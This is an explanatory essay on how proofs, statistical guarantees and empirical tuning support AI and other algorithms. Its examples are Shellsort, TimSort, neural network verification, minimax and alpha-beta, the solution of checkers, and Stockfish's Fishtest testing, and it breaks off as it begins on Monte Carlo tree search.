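# Theoretical understanding, empirical tuning and provability in AI algorithms

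## What it means to understand an algorithm and to prove something about it

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out. Some AI algorithms are supported by a theorem. Minimax search, a classic method for two-player board games, provably finds the best move if it can look ahead to the end of the game. Others, including the neural networks behind today's chatbots and image recognition, were developed largely by trial and error. Researchers tried many designs, kept the ones that scored well, and looked for an explanation afterwards, sometimes without finding one. *Empirical tuning* means choosing a design or setting because it scored better in trials, without a theory that predicted it would. How much this matters depends on what people want to claim about the finished system and what they mean by understanding it.

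### Three senses of "we understand it"

A person can understand an algorithm in different ways. They may have a theorem that, for every input of a certain kind, the output has a certain property. They may have a theory that predicts how fast or how accurate the algorithm will be before anyone runs it. Or they may be able to follow a single run and explain why this input led to that output. Someone can have some of these without the others, and sorting, or putting a list in order, is about the simplest task that shows this.

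In 1959 Donald Shell published Shellsort, a sorting method that builds on insertion sort. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and moves each to the left, a place at a time, until it is in the right spot among those already handled. Shellsort first applies this to items that lie far apart. With a gap of 5, it sorts the 1st, 6th and 11th items among themselves, then the 2nd, 7th and 12th, and so on. It repeats this with smaller gaps and finishes with a gap of 1. That last pass is ordinary insertion sort, which puts any list in order, and this is enough to prove that Shellsort is correct whatever the earlier gaps were.

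Shellsort's speed depends heavily on its gap sequence, and many of the best sequences came from experiments. Marcin Ciura's search in 2001 produced 701, 301, 132, 57, 23, 10, 4, 1. *Optimization Perspectives on Shellsort* (2023) reports sequences, also found by experiment, that needed fewer comparisons than all the well-known ones at the list sizes they were tuned for.

Du and Wan (2026), in *Shellsort with O(n log n) Average-Case Complexity*, have since proved that for every list length n, some gap sequence lets Shellsort sort a random list with an average number of comparisons that grows only as n log n, the best possible rate for any method that sorts by comparing items. This answers a question Robert Sedgewick raised in 1996. But the theorem applies to gaps that Du and Wan constructed, not to Ciura's, and its constants are enormous. The bound on a single pass, worked out from the proof,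 is about 8.5 million comparisons per item, while plain insertion sort on a million items never needs more than half a million per item. Gaps found by experiment are still the better choice for sorting a million items.

A theorem can also come without much insight. *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?* (Fung, 2021) presents a four-line program that goes through every pair of positions i and j and swaps the two items whenever the one at i is smaller than the one at j. It sorts every list into increasing order, though it looks like a beginner's mistake that would sort backwards. Fung found it by accident while making up wrong sorting algorithms. The proof is a short induction showing that after round i of the outer loop, the first i items are in order and the i-th is the largest in the whole list.

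TimSort had the opposite problem, a plausible explanation that was false. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. The program divides a list into "runs", stretches that are already in order, and merges them in a way meant to keep each run longer than the next two combined. If that rule holds for all runs, a small block of memory is enough to record their lengths. The program checked the rule only for the three most recent runs, on the assumption that the others would then satisfy it too. In *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) tried to prove this and failed, and the failed proof led them to an input that crashed Java's version. De Gouw and de Boer estimated that TimSort was by then running on billions of devices.

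Python's developers adopted the proposed repair, which checks four runs. Java's developers kept the old rule and adjusted some tuning values. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found another error in Java's correction. The same group had given what it believes was the first proof of TimSort's advertised speed, more than ten years after the program came into wide use. A program can be correct even if an explanation of it is wrong. Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017), in *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved that Java's other main sorting routine works, but found that a comment in its source code about what stays true throughout a loop is wrong.

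Anyone with a pencil can trace a run of these programs on a dozen items, but nobody can do it for a million, even though no step is hidden. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation from the input in reasonable time, and points out that a deep decision tree may fail this test while a compact neural network passes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, similarly notes in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* that some technically transparent systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes.

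### The training algorithm and the trained network

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and one more number, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A popular choice for this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The multipliers and added numbers are the network's *parameters*, and large networks have billions of them.

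A network that takes two numbers, a and b, and computes ReLU(a − b) + b is small enough to check by hand. If a is larger, the ReLU leaves a − b unchanged, and adding b gives a. Otherwise the ReLU gives 0 and the output is b. Either way, the output is the larger of the two.

A person can find those parameters by thinking, but nobody can do this for a network that recognises faces, so a *training algorithm* adjusts the parameters to fit a set of examples. This is usually some form of gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary parameters. It then repeatedly measures the error on the examples, calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter a step in the direction that reduces the error.

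The simplest case is a model with one parameter w that outputs w times its input, trained on a single example in which the input 2 should give 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², which is lowest at w = 3. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 2.6, then to 2.92, and approaches 3. With a step size of 0.3, it jumps to 5.8 and moves further from 3 with every step. Algebra shows that any positive step size below 0.25 works. Large networks have no such simple rule, and engineers mostly find a good step size by empirical tuning.

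Training produces the *trained network*, a fixed function whose numbers nobody chose by hand. Understanding the training algorithm doesn't mean understanding this function. Lipton's example of a well-understood training algorithm is the one for linear models, which provably reaches a unique solution even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks had no such guarantee when he wrote. Even if they had one, it would show only that training makes the error on the examples as low as possible, not what the trained network does with other inputs. Conversely, a proof about a network need not depend on how the network was made. The argument about the larger of two numbers holds for that network whether a person worked out its parameters or gradient descent found them.

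### What a proof about a program needs

Any such proof starts from a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, usually given as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. A specification for sorting, for example, must require that the output is in order and contains exactly the items that went in. Without the second requirement, a program that overwrites every item with zero would satisfy it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same two-part form for networks, where verification checks whether every permitted input leads to an acceptable output. A common example is local robustness, which requires that no sufficiently small change to a given picture changes the label the network assigns to it. A proof covers only what its specification states. The word "verified" in *A Verified Timsort C Implementation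 in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) refers mainly to the rule about run lengths, and much less to the other properties one might want from a sorting program.

The proof also needs a mathematical model of the program and its inputs, and that model may not match the program exactly. The argument about the little network treats a and b as real numbers, but a computer typically keeps only about 16 significant digits. If a is 1 and b is −10²⁰, then a − b is 10²⁰ + 1, which the machine rounds to 10²⁰, and adding b gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. The program gives a wrong answer even though the theorem is true, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

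The model of a system that acts in the world has to include its surroundings. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built "shields" for self-parking cars, which override a driving command when the estimated chance of avoiding a collision is too low. The estimate comes from a model in which pedestrians' speeds follow a normal distribution, with separate versions for adults, elders and children. It does not account for a child who behaves differently from the model.

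Finally, a proof has a chain of inference, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule, so that somebody else can check it without trusting whoever found it. By de Gouw and de Boer's count, the proof for the repaired TimSort took more than two million steps, most of them carried out by a verification tool called KeY. Because proofs can be checked, it need not matter that a language model obtained Du and Wan's. Du and Wan say they verified the arguments in detail, and any reader can do the same. A *guarantee* is a proved statement about a system's behaviour, together with the assumptions under which it holds.

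### Kinds of support, from strongest to weakest

Research on Shellsort includes claims with every level of support that matters for AI. The strongest support is a proof that Shellsort is certain to sort every list, whatever gaps it uses, as long as the last gap is 1.

Below that is a proved probability bound. Du and Wan draw most of their gaps at random and prove that, with probability at least one half, a single draw gives a sequence whose average cost stays within a fixed multiple of n log n. The bound is certain, but a particular draw may still give a bad sequence.

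A *statistical guarantee* is weaker still. It is a bound on the failure rate, proved from sampled trials on the assumption that they resemble later use. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, since a system that failed more often would pass all 3,000 trials less than one time in twenty. Du and Wan reason in a similar way when they construct a fixed gap sequence. Their procedure tests candidate gaps on random lists, and a standard inequality limits the chance that the sample averages are misleading. They can be sure that the trials resemble the later use because their theorem is about random lists, but anyone giving such a guarantee for a system used by the public has to assume the resemblance.

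The lowest level of understanding is a regularity seen in experiments. Du and Wan cite 2025 work by Hu in which the comparison counts for one Shellsort gap sequence fitted the n log n pattern. This is evidence for the pattern, but it could still fail on longer lists. Several older formulas for Shellsort's average performance failed once lists reached millions of items.

### Sound and complete verifiers

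A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a system satisfies a specification. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property true. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, reaches a definite answer on every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound.

The earlier network, which computes ReLU(a − b) + b, never outputs more than 1 when a and b lie between 0 and 1. A fast verifier might try to prove this with interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and adding b gives a value between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the bound, because the method ignores that the b it adds is the same b it subtracted. Interval arithmetic is sound, because the true output always lies inside the computed range,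 but it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true bound such as this one.

Splitting the problem into two cases at the ReLU fixes this. If a is at least b, the output is a; otherwise it is b, and neither exceeds 1. But every further ReLU can double the number of cases, and 300 of them could give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) classifies the general problem for ReLU networks as NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large instances. Verifiers often don't need an exact answer. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, a sound lower bound of zero or more is enough to show that an output never falls below zero. A complete verifier can try such bounds first and split into cases only where they are too loose.

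The definition of completeness varies slightly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms. For a sound verifier that always answers yes or no, the definitions are equivalent.

### Why safety is at stake

A proposal for a safe AI system is a claim about situations that nobody has met yet. Tests support that claim only to the extent that those situations resemble the tested ones, and the test results may not reveal the differences. Lipton recounts a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose that treatment and the prediction would become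 false. Using the model would therefore cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. More tests on the same kind of records would not have revealed this. A proof covers every situation that its mathematical model describes, including untested ones, but it supports a safety claim only if that model is accurate and the specification captures what people mean by harm. For the pneumonia system, the mathematical model would have to describe how doctors' decisions change once they see the predictions.

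## Minimax search: an algorithm with a complete theory

Minimax search works through every way a game such as chess or checkers could continue and picks the move with the best outcome against an opponent who always finds the best reply. A short proof shows that this is perfect play, provided the search reaches the end of the game. In chess it usually can't, so chess programs have to stop early and estimate the outcome, and the proof doesn't cover moves chosen this way.

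### The value of a game

Textbooks usually call the two players Max and Min. Both see the whole position, and there are no dice or shuffled cards. The rules end every game after a limited number of moves. Each finished game has a score, which Max tries to maximize and Min tries to minimize. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*. In chess, the score could be 1 if Max wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Min wins. Chess always ends because a long enough stretch without a capture or a pawn move makes the game a draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.

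Minimax gives every position P a value V(P), according to three rules:

- If the game is over at P, V(P) is the final score.
- If it is Max's turn, V(P) is the largest value among the positions Max can move to.
- If it is Min's turn, V(P) is the smallest value among the positions Min can move to.

Suppose Max chooses among moves A, B and C, Min then chooses one of three replies, and the game ends. The final scores are 5, 7 and 6 after A; 4, 9 and 8 after B; and 3, 2 and 9 after C. Min's best replies lead to scores of 5, 4 and 2 respectively, so Max should play A, and the value of the game is 5. Move B has the highest average score, 7, but Max could expect that average only against an opponent who replied at random.

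The theorem is that from any position P, Max can guarantee a score of at least V(P) however Min plays, and Min can guarantee a score of at most V(P) however Max plays. The proof is by induction on the height of P, the largest number of moves that could follow P.

At height 0 the game is over and the score is V(P), so both guarantees hold. Now suppose P has greater height and the theorem holds for all positions of smaller height, which include every position one move after P. If it is Max's turn, Max can move to the position with the largest value, which equals V(P), and guarantee at least that much from there. Whichever position Max moves to, its value is at most V(P), so Min can hold the score to V(P) or less. If it is Min's turn, the same argument works with the players exchanged. The theorem therefore holds at every height.

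The two guarantees are equal, so neither player can force a better result. In chess, every position is therefore a win that White can force, a win that Black can force, or a draw that each side can force. Nobody knows which of these the starting position is. Shannon showed that White can at least draw in a variant where players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the starting position. Since White had no winning move there, Black has none either.

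The guarantee holds against every opponent, but minimax is not designed to exploit a weak one. If several moves lead to a draw under best play, minimax gives them all the value 0, even if one sets a trap that most people would fall into.

The theorem is often named after Ernst Zermelo, for his 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker translated that paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that, contrary to many textbooks, Zermelo did not reason backwards from the end of the game. The first proof to do so seems to be in a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Zermelo mostly wanted to know how long a forced win could take, and claimed that it never needs more moves than the game has positions. He argued that a longer win would repeat some position, and that White could have won sooner by playing the first time as he did the second. Dénes König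 noticed more than a decade later that this assumes Black would also reply in the same way. Zermelo then gave a new proof, and László Kalmár showed soon afterwards that the original idea of winning without repeating a position was also sound.

### Skipping moves without changing the answer

Max can find the best move and its value in the small game above by reading only five of the nine scores. After reading 5, 7 and 6, Max knows that move A is worth 5. The first reply to B gives 4, so B is worth at most 4, and Max can ignore the other two replies because A is already better. The first reply to C gives 3, which rules out C in the same way. Max never learns that C is actually worth 2, but only needs to know that it is worth at most 3.

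*Alpha-beta pruning* applies this idea throughout a game tree. During the search, it keeps two numbers. Alpha is the best score that Max can already guarantee through an alternative earlier in the line of play, and beta is the lowest score to which Min can already limit Max. The search stops exploring a position as soon as its value must be alpha or less, or beta or more, because one of the players would have no reason to let the game get there.

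To prove that this is safe, we first state exactly what the search of a position P returns. If V(P) lies strictly between alpha and beta, the search returns V(P). If V(P) is alpha or less, it returns a number no larger than alpha, and if V(P) is beta or more, it returns a number no smaller than beta. These claims hold when the game is over, because the search then returns the exact score.

For any other position P, the proof is again by induction on height. On Max's turn, the search tries the moves one by one and keeps the best value so far. The lower bound for each new move is the larger of that value and alpha. A move worth no more than the lower bound returns a value no larger than the bound, so it cannot wrongly become the best move. A move worth more than the bound but less than beta returns its exact value and becomes the new best. A move worth beta or more ends the search of P, which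 is correct because P is then worth at least beta too. The proof for Min's turn is the same, with the roles of the bounds swapped and the inequalities reversed. The search starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, so the final answer is exact.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If Max had examined C first, then B, then A, no reply would have ruled anything out and Max would have read all nine scores. Suppose every position has b moves and the search goes d moves deep. Plain minimax reads b^d leaves, which are the positions where the search stops. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published an analysis of alpha-beta in which the best case is

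b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. No other method of searching such a tree can be certain of the value with fewer.

The formula follows from the two guarantees in the theorem. To show that Max can get at least V, we need one good move at each of Max's turns and every reply at each of Min's. In the small game, this requires the three leaves after A. To show that Min can hold Max to V, we need every move by Max and one good reply to each, which gives the leaves 5, 4 and 3. The two sets share one leaf, the 5 that results when both players follow their strategies, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 leaves.

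With 35 moves per position, roughly the average in chess, and a depth of 8, plain minimax evaluates about 2.25 trillion leaves. Alpha-beta evaluates 3,001,249, about 750,000 times fewer, if it always tries the best move first. No program can guarantee that order, because finding the best moves is the purpose of the search. Programmers choose an order that usually works, such as trying captures first, and tune it empirically. As with the gaps in Shellsort, a poor choice slows the program but never makes the answer wrong.

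The idea looks obvious in hindsight, but John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, remarked that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it, even though people reason this way when they play. His remark is reproduced on ChessProgramming.org's page *Alpha Beta*.

### A solution that nobody can run

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs of moves give 10^120 possible games. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Alpha-beta at its best would halve the exponent, but 10^60 games are still far too many to examine. Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

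Minimax is therefore an *unbounded solution* to chess, a program that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. Edgar Allan Poe's reasoning about chess, done without such a solution, helps show why one is useful. In 1836 Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured as a public attraction. He concluded, correctly, that it concealed a human player, partly because he thought no machine could play chess at all. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but that no move in chess does, since the opponent is free to choose.

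The minimax theorem shows the flaw in this argument. A machine does not have to predict its opponent's move if it has a reply to every possible move. Shannon criticised another of Poe's arguments, that the Turk could not be a real machine because it sometimes lost and a real machine would win every game. Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is no harder to build than one that wins occasionally.

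The online encyclopedia entry *Mechanical Turk (example)*, from Arbital, uses Poe's mistake to argue that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what the problem requires. Poe had noticed that the huge number of possible continuations makes chess hard, but he did not think of searching through them. People have since used the same example to argue that theory should come first in AI safety work.

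The history also shows how little an unbounded solution may help in practice. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Some practical progress also came before the theory. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that one ending and didn't need a general method for searching games.

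### What remains when the search stops early

As a practical method, Shannon proposed searching a few moves ahead and then applying an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good a position is without searching to the end of the game. A few games have an exact evaluation function. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses against correct play. A machine that uses this rule can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead.

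Nobody has found such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that a simple one exists. His example of an approximate function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for certain weak pawns and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon called the last two numbers rough estimates and thought that experiments should decide how much each feature counts. Today's strongest programs still combine search with parts that people tuned by trial or trained on data.

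The induction proof still works for a search that stops after d moves, but it applies to a shortened game that ends there, with the evaluation function giving the score. Minimax plays this shortened game perfectly, and alpha-beta finds the same answer faster. Whether the chosen move is also good in real chess depends on the evaluation function's estimates.

Minimax still guarantees a value within ε of the true one if every estimate is within ε of its true value, because taking the largest or smallest of several numbers cannot increase the largest error. But this helps only if ε is small compared with the differences between moves, and nobody can promise that for a count of pieces. For example, if the search stops just after White has captured Black's queen, White seems to be 9 points ahead, but Black may be about to capture White's queen in return. Searching deeper doesn't shrink the bound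 either, unless the estimates are better at greater depth.

Shannon suggested applying the evaluation function only in quiet positions, where no such exchange is under way. He also suggested examining only moves that look worth exploring. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot affect the answer, but there is no comparable proof for Shannon's filter, which skips moves that look bad. He warned that a move which seems to give away a piece is often very strong. A program with such a filter can overlook the one reply that defeats its plan, so it may not play even the shortened game perfectly.

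### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes mistakes more likely, contrary to what one would expect.

In the simplest of these trees, every position offers two moves. A winning player has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it, while both of a losing player's moves lose. Suppose the evaluation function returns only "Max wins" or "Min wins" and is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently at each position. If Max is winning and chooses at random when both moves look equally good, searching one move ahead finds the right move 90 percent of the time. This falls to 83 percent when searching three moves ahead, 73 percent with five and 64 percent with seven. As the search gets deeper, it approaches 50 percent, the same as choosing every move at random.

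A single step of the calculation shows how errors build up. If it is Min's turn and Max is winning, both of Min's moves lead to positions that Max wins. Minimax evaluates the position correctly only if it evaluates both of those correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error rate rises from 10 to 19 percent. For positions that Min is winning, the error rate falls at this step, but only from 10 to 9 percent. At Max's turns the roles are reversed, so both kinds of error grow as the search gets deeper.

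Nau's theorem covers trees in which a winning player has m moves that keep the win and n that lose it. As the search depth grows, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random move. This happens because all moves become increasingly likely to receive the same value, so the program has to choose among them at random. The theorem holds for all but finitely many choices of m and n and for almost every pattern of errors, as long as the errors are independent and the search does not reach the end of the game.

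Independent errors are a strong assumption, and the trees are artificial. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) therefore examines a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it contains a one, the player who moved last wins. The number of ones still on the board is a sensible evaluation function, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end. Even so, 15 moves from the end, a search one move deep finds the correct move 58.8 percent of the time, and a search 13 moves deep only 50.1 percent. A search 14 moves deep gets close enough to the end to determine who wins, and it finds the correct move 100 percent of the time.

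Nau then changed how the board is filled so that positions one move apart tend to be similarly strong, keeping the rules and the evaluation function the same. In 3,200 simulated games of this kind, the rate of correct choices 14 moves from the end rose from 87.7 percent at a search depth of 1 to 98.1 percent at a depth of 12. Chess probably resembles this version more, since one move rarely changes everything about a position. This similarity suggests why deeper search works in chess, but nobody has proved this explanation.

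*Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) describes a model in which positions have real-number values and deeper search usually helps. But *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports that in every real game tested, deeper search sometimes hurts. The games were two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) attributed the general belief in deeper search to practice, where deeper-searching programs have almost always played better, rather than to any theoretical model. A chess programmer who expects deeper search to help is relying on a pattern seen in experiments, even though the search algorithm itself comes with a theorem.

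### Checkers, solved to the end

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In 1963 a program by Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player, and the win was exaggerated until some people claimed that checkers was solved. It was not solved until 2007, when Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers is solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

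They worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the earlier results at each step. This gave a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so games reach these positions quickly.

Working from the beginning of the game, a program called the manager kept track of the proof so far and chose which positions to examine next. It passed them first to Chinook, the group's checkers program, which used alpha-beta and typically looked 17 to 23 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If Chinook could not prove a result, a second solver used a search designed specifically for proofs.

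Chinook's estimates guided the work but were not part of the proof. The manager first treated every score above a certain threshold as a win and worked out what would follow. Then it raised the threshold and filled in the gaps, until only proved wins counted as wins. A misleading estimate could waste computing time but not make the final result false.

As with alpha-beta, the group could leave much of the game unsearched. It had to solve only 19 of roughly 300 possible three-move openings, and for many of those it only had to show that Black could not win. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. The group estimated that alpha-beta alone would have needed about 10^21, even under very optimistic assumptions. The project began in 1989, stalled in 1996 and resumed in 2001 on much faster computers, which took a month to repeat seven years' work on the eight-piece database.

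Game theorists call this result a weak solution. It includes a strategy that never loses from the starting position, whichever side the program plays. It does not give the value of every position that could arise, and if the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not include a way to win.

A computation this long can go wrong in many ways. One problem was a mismatch between the game and the mathematical model. Repeating a position can lead to a draw, so a position's value may depend on how the players reached it, and a search that uses only the board position can wrongly count it as a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues developed an improved algorithm to deal with this. They also checked all results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the calculations. Comparing the main lines by hand with published human analysis revealed no errors in the computer's results and some unimportant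 ones in the human analysis.

They also argued that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the result for the starting position. This is plausible for an isolated error, such as a fault in copying data. The argument is weaker for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way, so the independent checks matter more there. The group stored only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because the whole proof would have taken many tens of terabytes. Anyone who wants to see the rest has to rerun the solver, which takes about two minutes per position, or nearly 40 years for all ten million on one computer of the time.

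## Chess and Go programs that combine search with tuned or learned parts

Chess and Go are far too large to solve the way Schaeffer's group solved checkers. The strongest programs for both games look ahead, but they also rely on shortcuts, constants and neural networks that developers kept because the programs won more games with them. Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, is a useful example because its code and the test results behind each change are public.

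### What Stockfish keeps of alpha-beta

Stockfish runs an alpha-beta search to a depth of one move, then two, and so on until its time is up. Several of its refinements cannot change the result. It often starts with alpha and beta close together, which lets it skip more moves. If the value falls outside that range, it searches again with a wider one. Once it has found a forced checkmate, it ignores lines that are too long to contain a faster one. In endings with few pieces, it can look up the result in a precomputed table, as the checkers program did.

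Stockfish also stores the values of positions it has searched so that it can reuse them if another order of moves leads to the same position. This is slightly unsafe because, as in checkers, a position's value can depend on how the players reached it. Stockfish therefore stops using stored values to cut off the search once each side has made 45 moves without a capture or pawn move, when a draw under the rules is near. In the 2025 search code, the developers call this a partial workaround.

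Other shortcuts are inexact, and Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, presents them as assumptions. In *null-move pruning*, the program skips a player's turn and runs a shallower search. If the player's score still reaches beta, Stockfish assumes that a real move would reach it too. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where a position is bad only because the player has to move. Zugzwang is common when a player has only a king and pawns, so Stockfish doesn't use the shortcut for that player. At depths of 16 or more, it also checks the result with a second search.

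*Futility pruning* skips quiet moves, such as those that capture nothing, when the position looks so bad that a quiet move is unlikely to rescue it. *Late move pruning* skips all remaining quiet moves after the first few. With four moves left to look ahead, the 2025 version usually does this after the ninth move, or after the nineteenth if the player's position has been improving. *Late move reductions* search later moves less deeply and repeat the search at greater depth only if the shallow result is surprisingly good, so a strong move that looks bad at first is not searched again.

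In plain alpha-beta, move order affects only the speed of the search, but in Stockfish it also determines which moves the program skips, so it can change the result. Unlike the result of Shannon's fixed-depth search, Stockfish's result isn't exact for a shortened game, because whether the program skips a move depends on the values of alpha and beta at that moment.

Stockfish's evaluation function is now a neural network. According to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's wiki, the older function built from experts' chess concepts was about 250 Elo points weaker, and the developers removed it in August 2023. A lead of 250 points on the Elo scale, which measures relative playing strength, means scoring about 81 percent, with a draw counting as half a point. Nobody has proved a useful bound on the network's error, so the earlier argument about estimates within ε of the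 truth gives no practical guarantee. Stockfish reserves a range of scores for forced wins and losses and clips the network's output to stay outside that range, which keeps estimates separate from proven results.

### How Fishtest decides

The search code contains many numbers that no theory predicts. For example, at many positions Stockfish cuts the search short if the evaluation is more than 461 + 315d² below alpha, where d is the remaining depth. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a method the developers can use for tuning, which changes many parameters at once by small random amounts, plays games, and moves the parameters towards the values that gave better results.

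A proposed change then has to pass tests on Fishtest, which runs games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. It normally has to pass once in short games and once in longer ones. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives the same procedure for new neural networks.

Fishtest uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two hypotheses about how much strength the change adds. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's usual pairs as 0 and 2 Elo points for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. As the results come in, the platform calculates the log-likelihood ratio,

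LLR = ln(probability of these results under the larger gain / their probability under the smaller gain).

The change passes if the LLR reaches about 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. These thresholds come from the chosen error rates of 5 percent, since ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

The test limits wrong passes because every series of results that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as likely under the larger gain as under the smaller one. The total probability of passing is therefore also at least 19 times as high under the larger gain. No probability exceeds 1, so a change with only the smaller gain passes at most one time in 19, or 5.3 percent. If a change with the larger gain passes 95 percent of the time, the limit is 95/19, or exactly 5 percent. The same reasoning limits wrong rejections.

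Fishtest scores games in pairs, each with five possible totals, because this requires fewer games than counting wins, draws and losses separately. It also states its bounds in "normalized" Elo, which measures a lead relative to the random variation in results, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws.

In January 2025 the developer Daniel Monroe proposed adding a term to the margin for futility pruning. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) records that the change passed after 545,504 short games, with 1,072 more wins than losses. That lead, about 1.3 normalized Elo points, lies between the two hypotheses, so the results favoured the larger gain only slightly and the test took a long time. The change then passed 125,994 long games with 504 more wins than losses.

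### What a passed test establishes

When a change passes, the results were about 19 times as likely under the larger gain as under the smaller one. A change with no more than the smaller gain would pass only about 5 percent of the time. The probability that a passing change is an improvement also depends on how many proposed changes are good, so it need not be 95 percent. Suppose developers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 give the larger gain and 900 give only the smaller. About 95 of the good ideas pass, along with 45 of the others, so about a third of the accepted changes give only the smaller gain. Developers run the second test, in longer games, partly to remove these changes.

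A change can pass testing without winning more games than it loses. When developers simplify the code, they test whether the results fit a gain of 0.25 points better than a loss of 1.75 points. One simplification passed its long test with 79,893 wins and 79,973 losses (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250213-1845*, 2025). These results fit a tiny gain much better than a loss of 1.75 points, but they are also compatible with a tiny loss, and many tiny losses could add up. Next Chess Move plays each development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, an older release, which would reveal a large accumulated loss.

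The 5 percent is approximate because Fishtest has to estimate some unknown quantities from the games, and the theory behind this generalized test becomes exact only as the permitted error rates approach zero. The developers have checked many of the formulas by simulation. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, the test also assumes that each result has the same probability on every volunteer's computer, and the platform runs a statistical check for computers whose results stand out.

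The result of a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) also depends on how Elo is defined. A programmer in the forum discussion *Getting SPRT right* entered the same record of 716 wins, 591 losses and 2,163 draws into two testing programs with nominally identical bounds. One gave a log-likelihood ratio of 2.99 and the other 4.37, most likely because they used different Elo scales.

Even if every assumption holds, the test measures only average results against the previous version of Stockfish, from a particular set of openings and at particular speeds. It doesn't show how well the program will play in any single position or against an opponent who has searched for a weakness. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026) shows that developers still used the thresholds of ±2.94 in May 2026.

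### Monte Carlo tree search and its theorem

Alpha-beta needs a good evaluation function, and for decades nobody could write one for Go. *Monte Carlo tree search* estimates a move's value by averaging the results of many sampled continuations. Each pass, or *visit*, follows moves down the tree built so far, adds a new position, estimates its value and updates the averages along the path. The search has to divide its visits between moves that look best and moves it has hardly tried.

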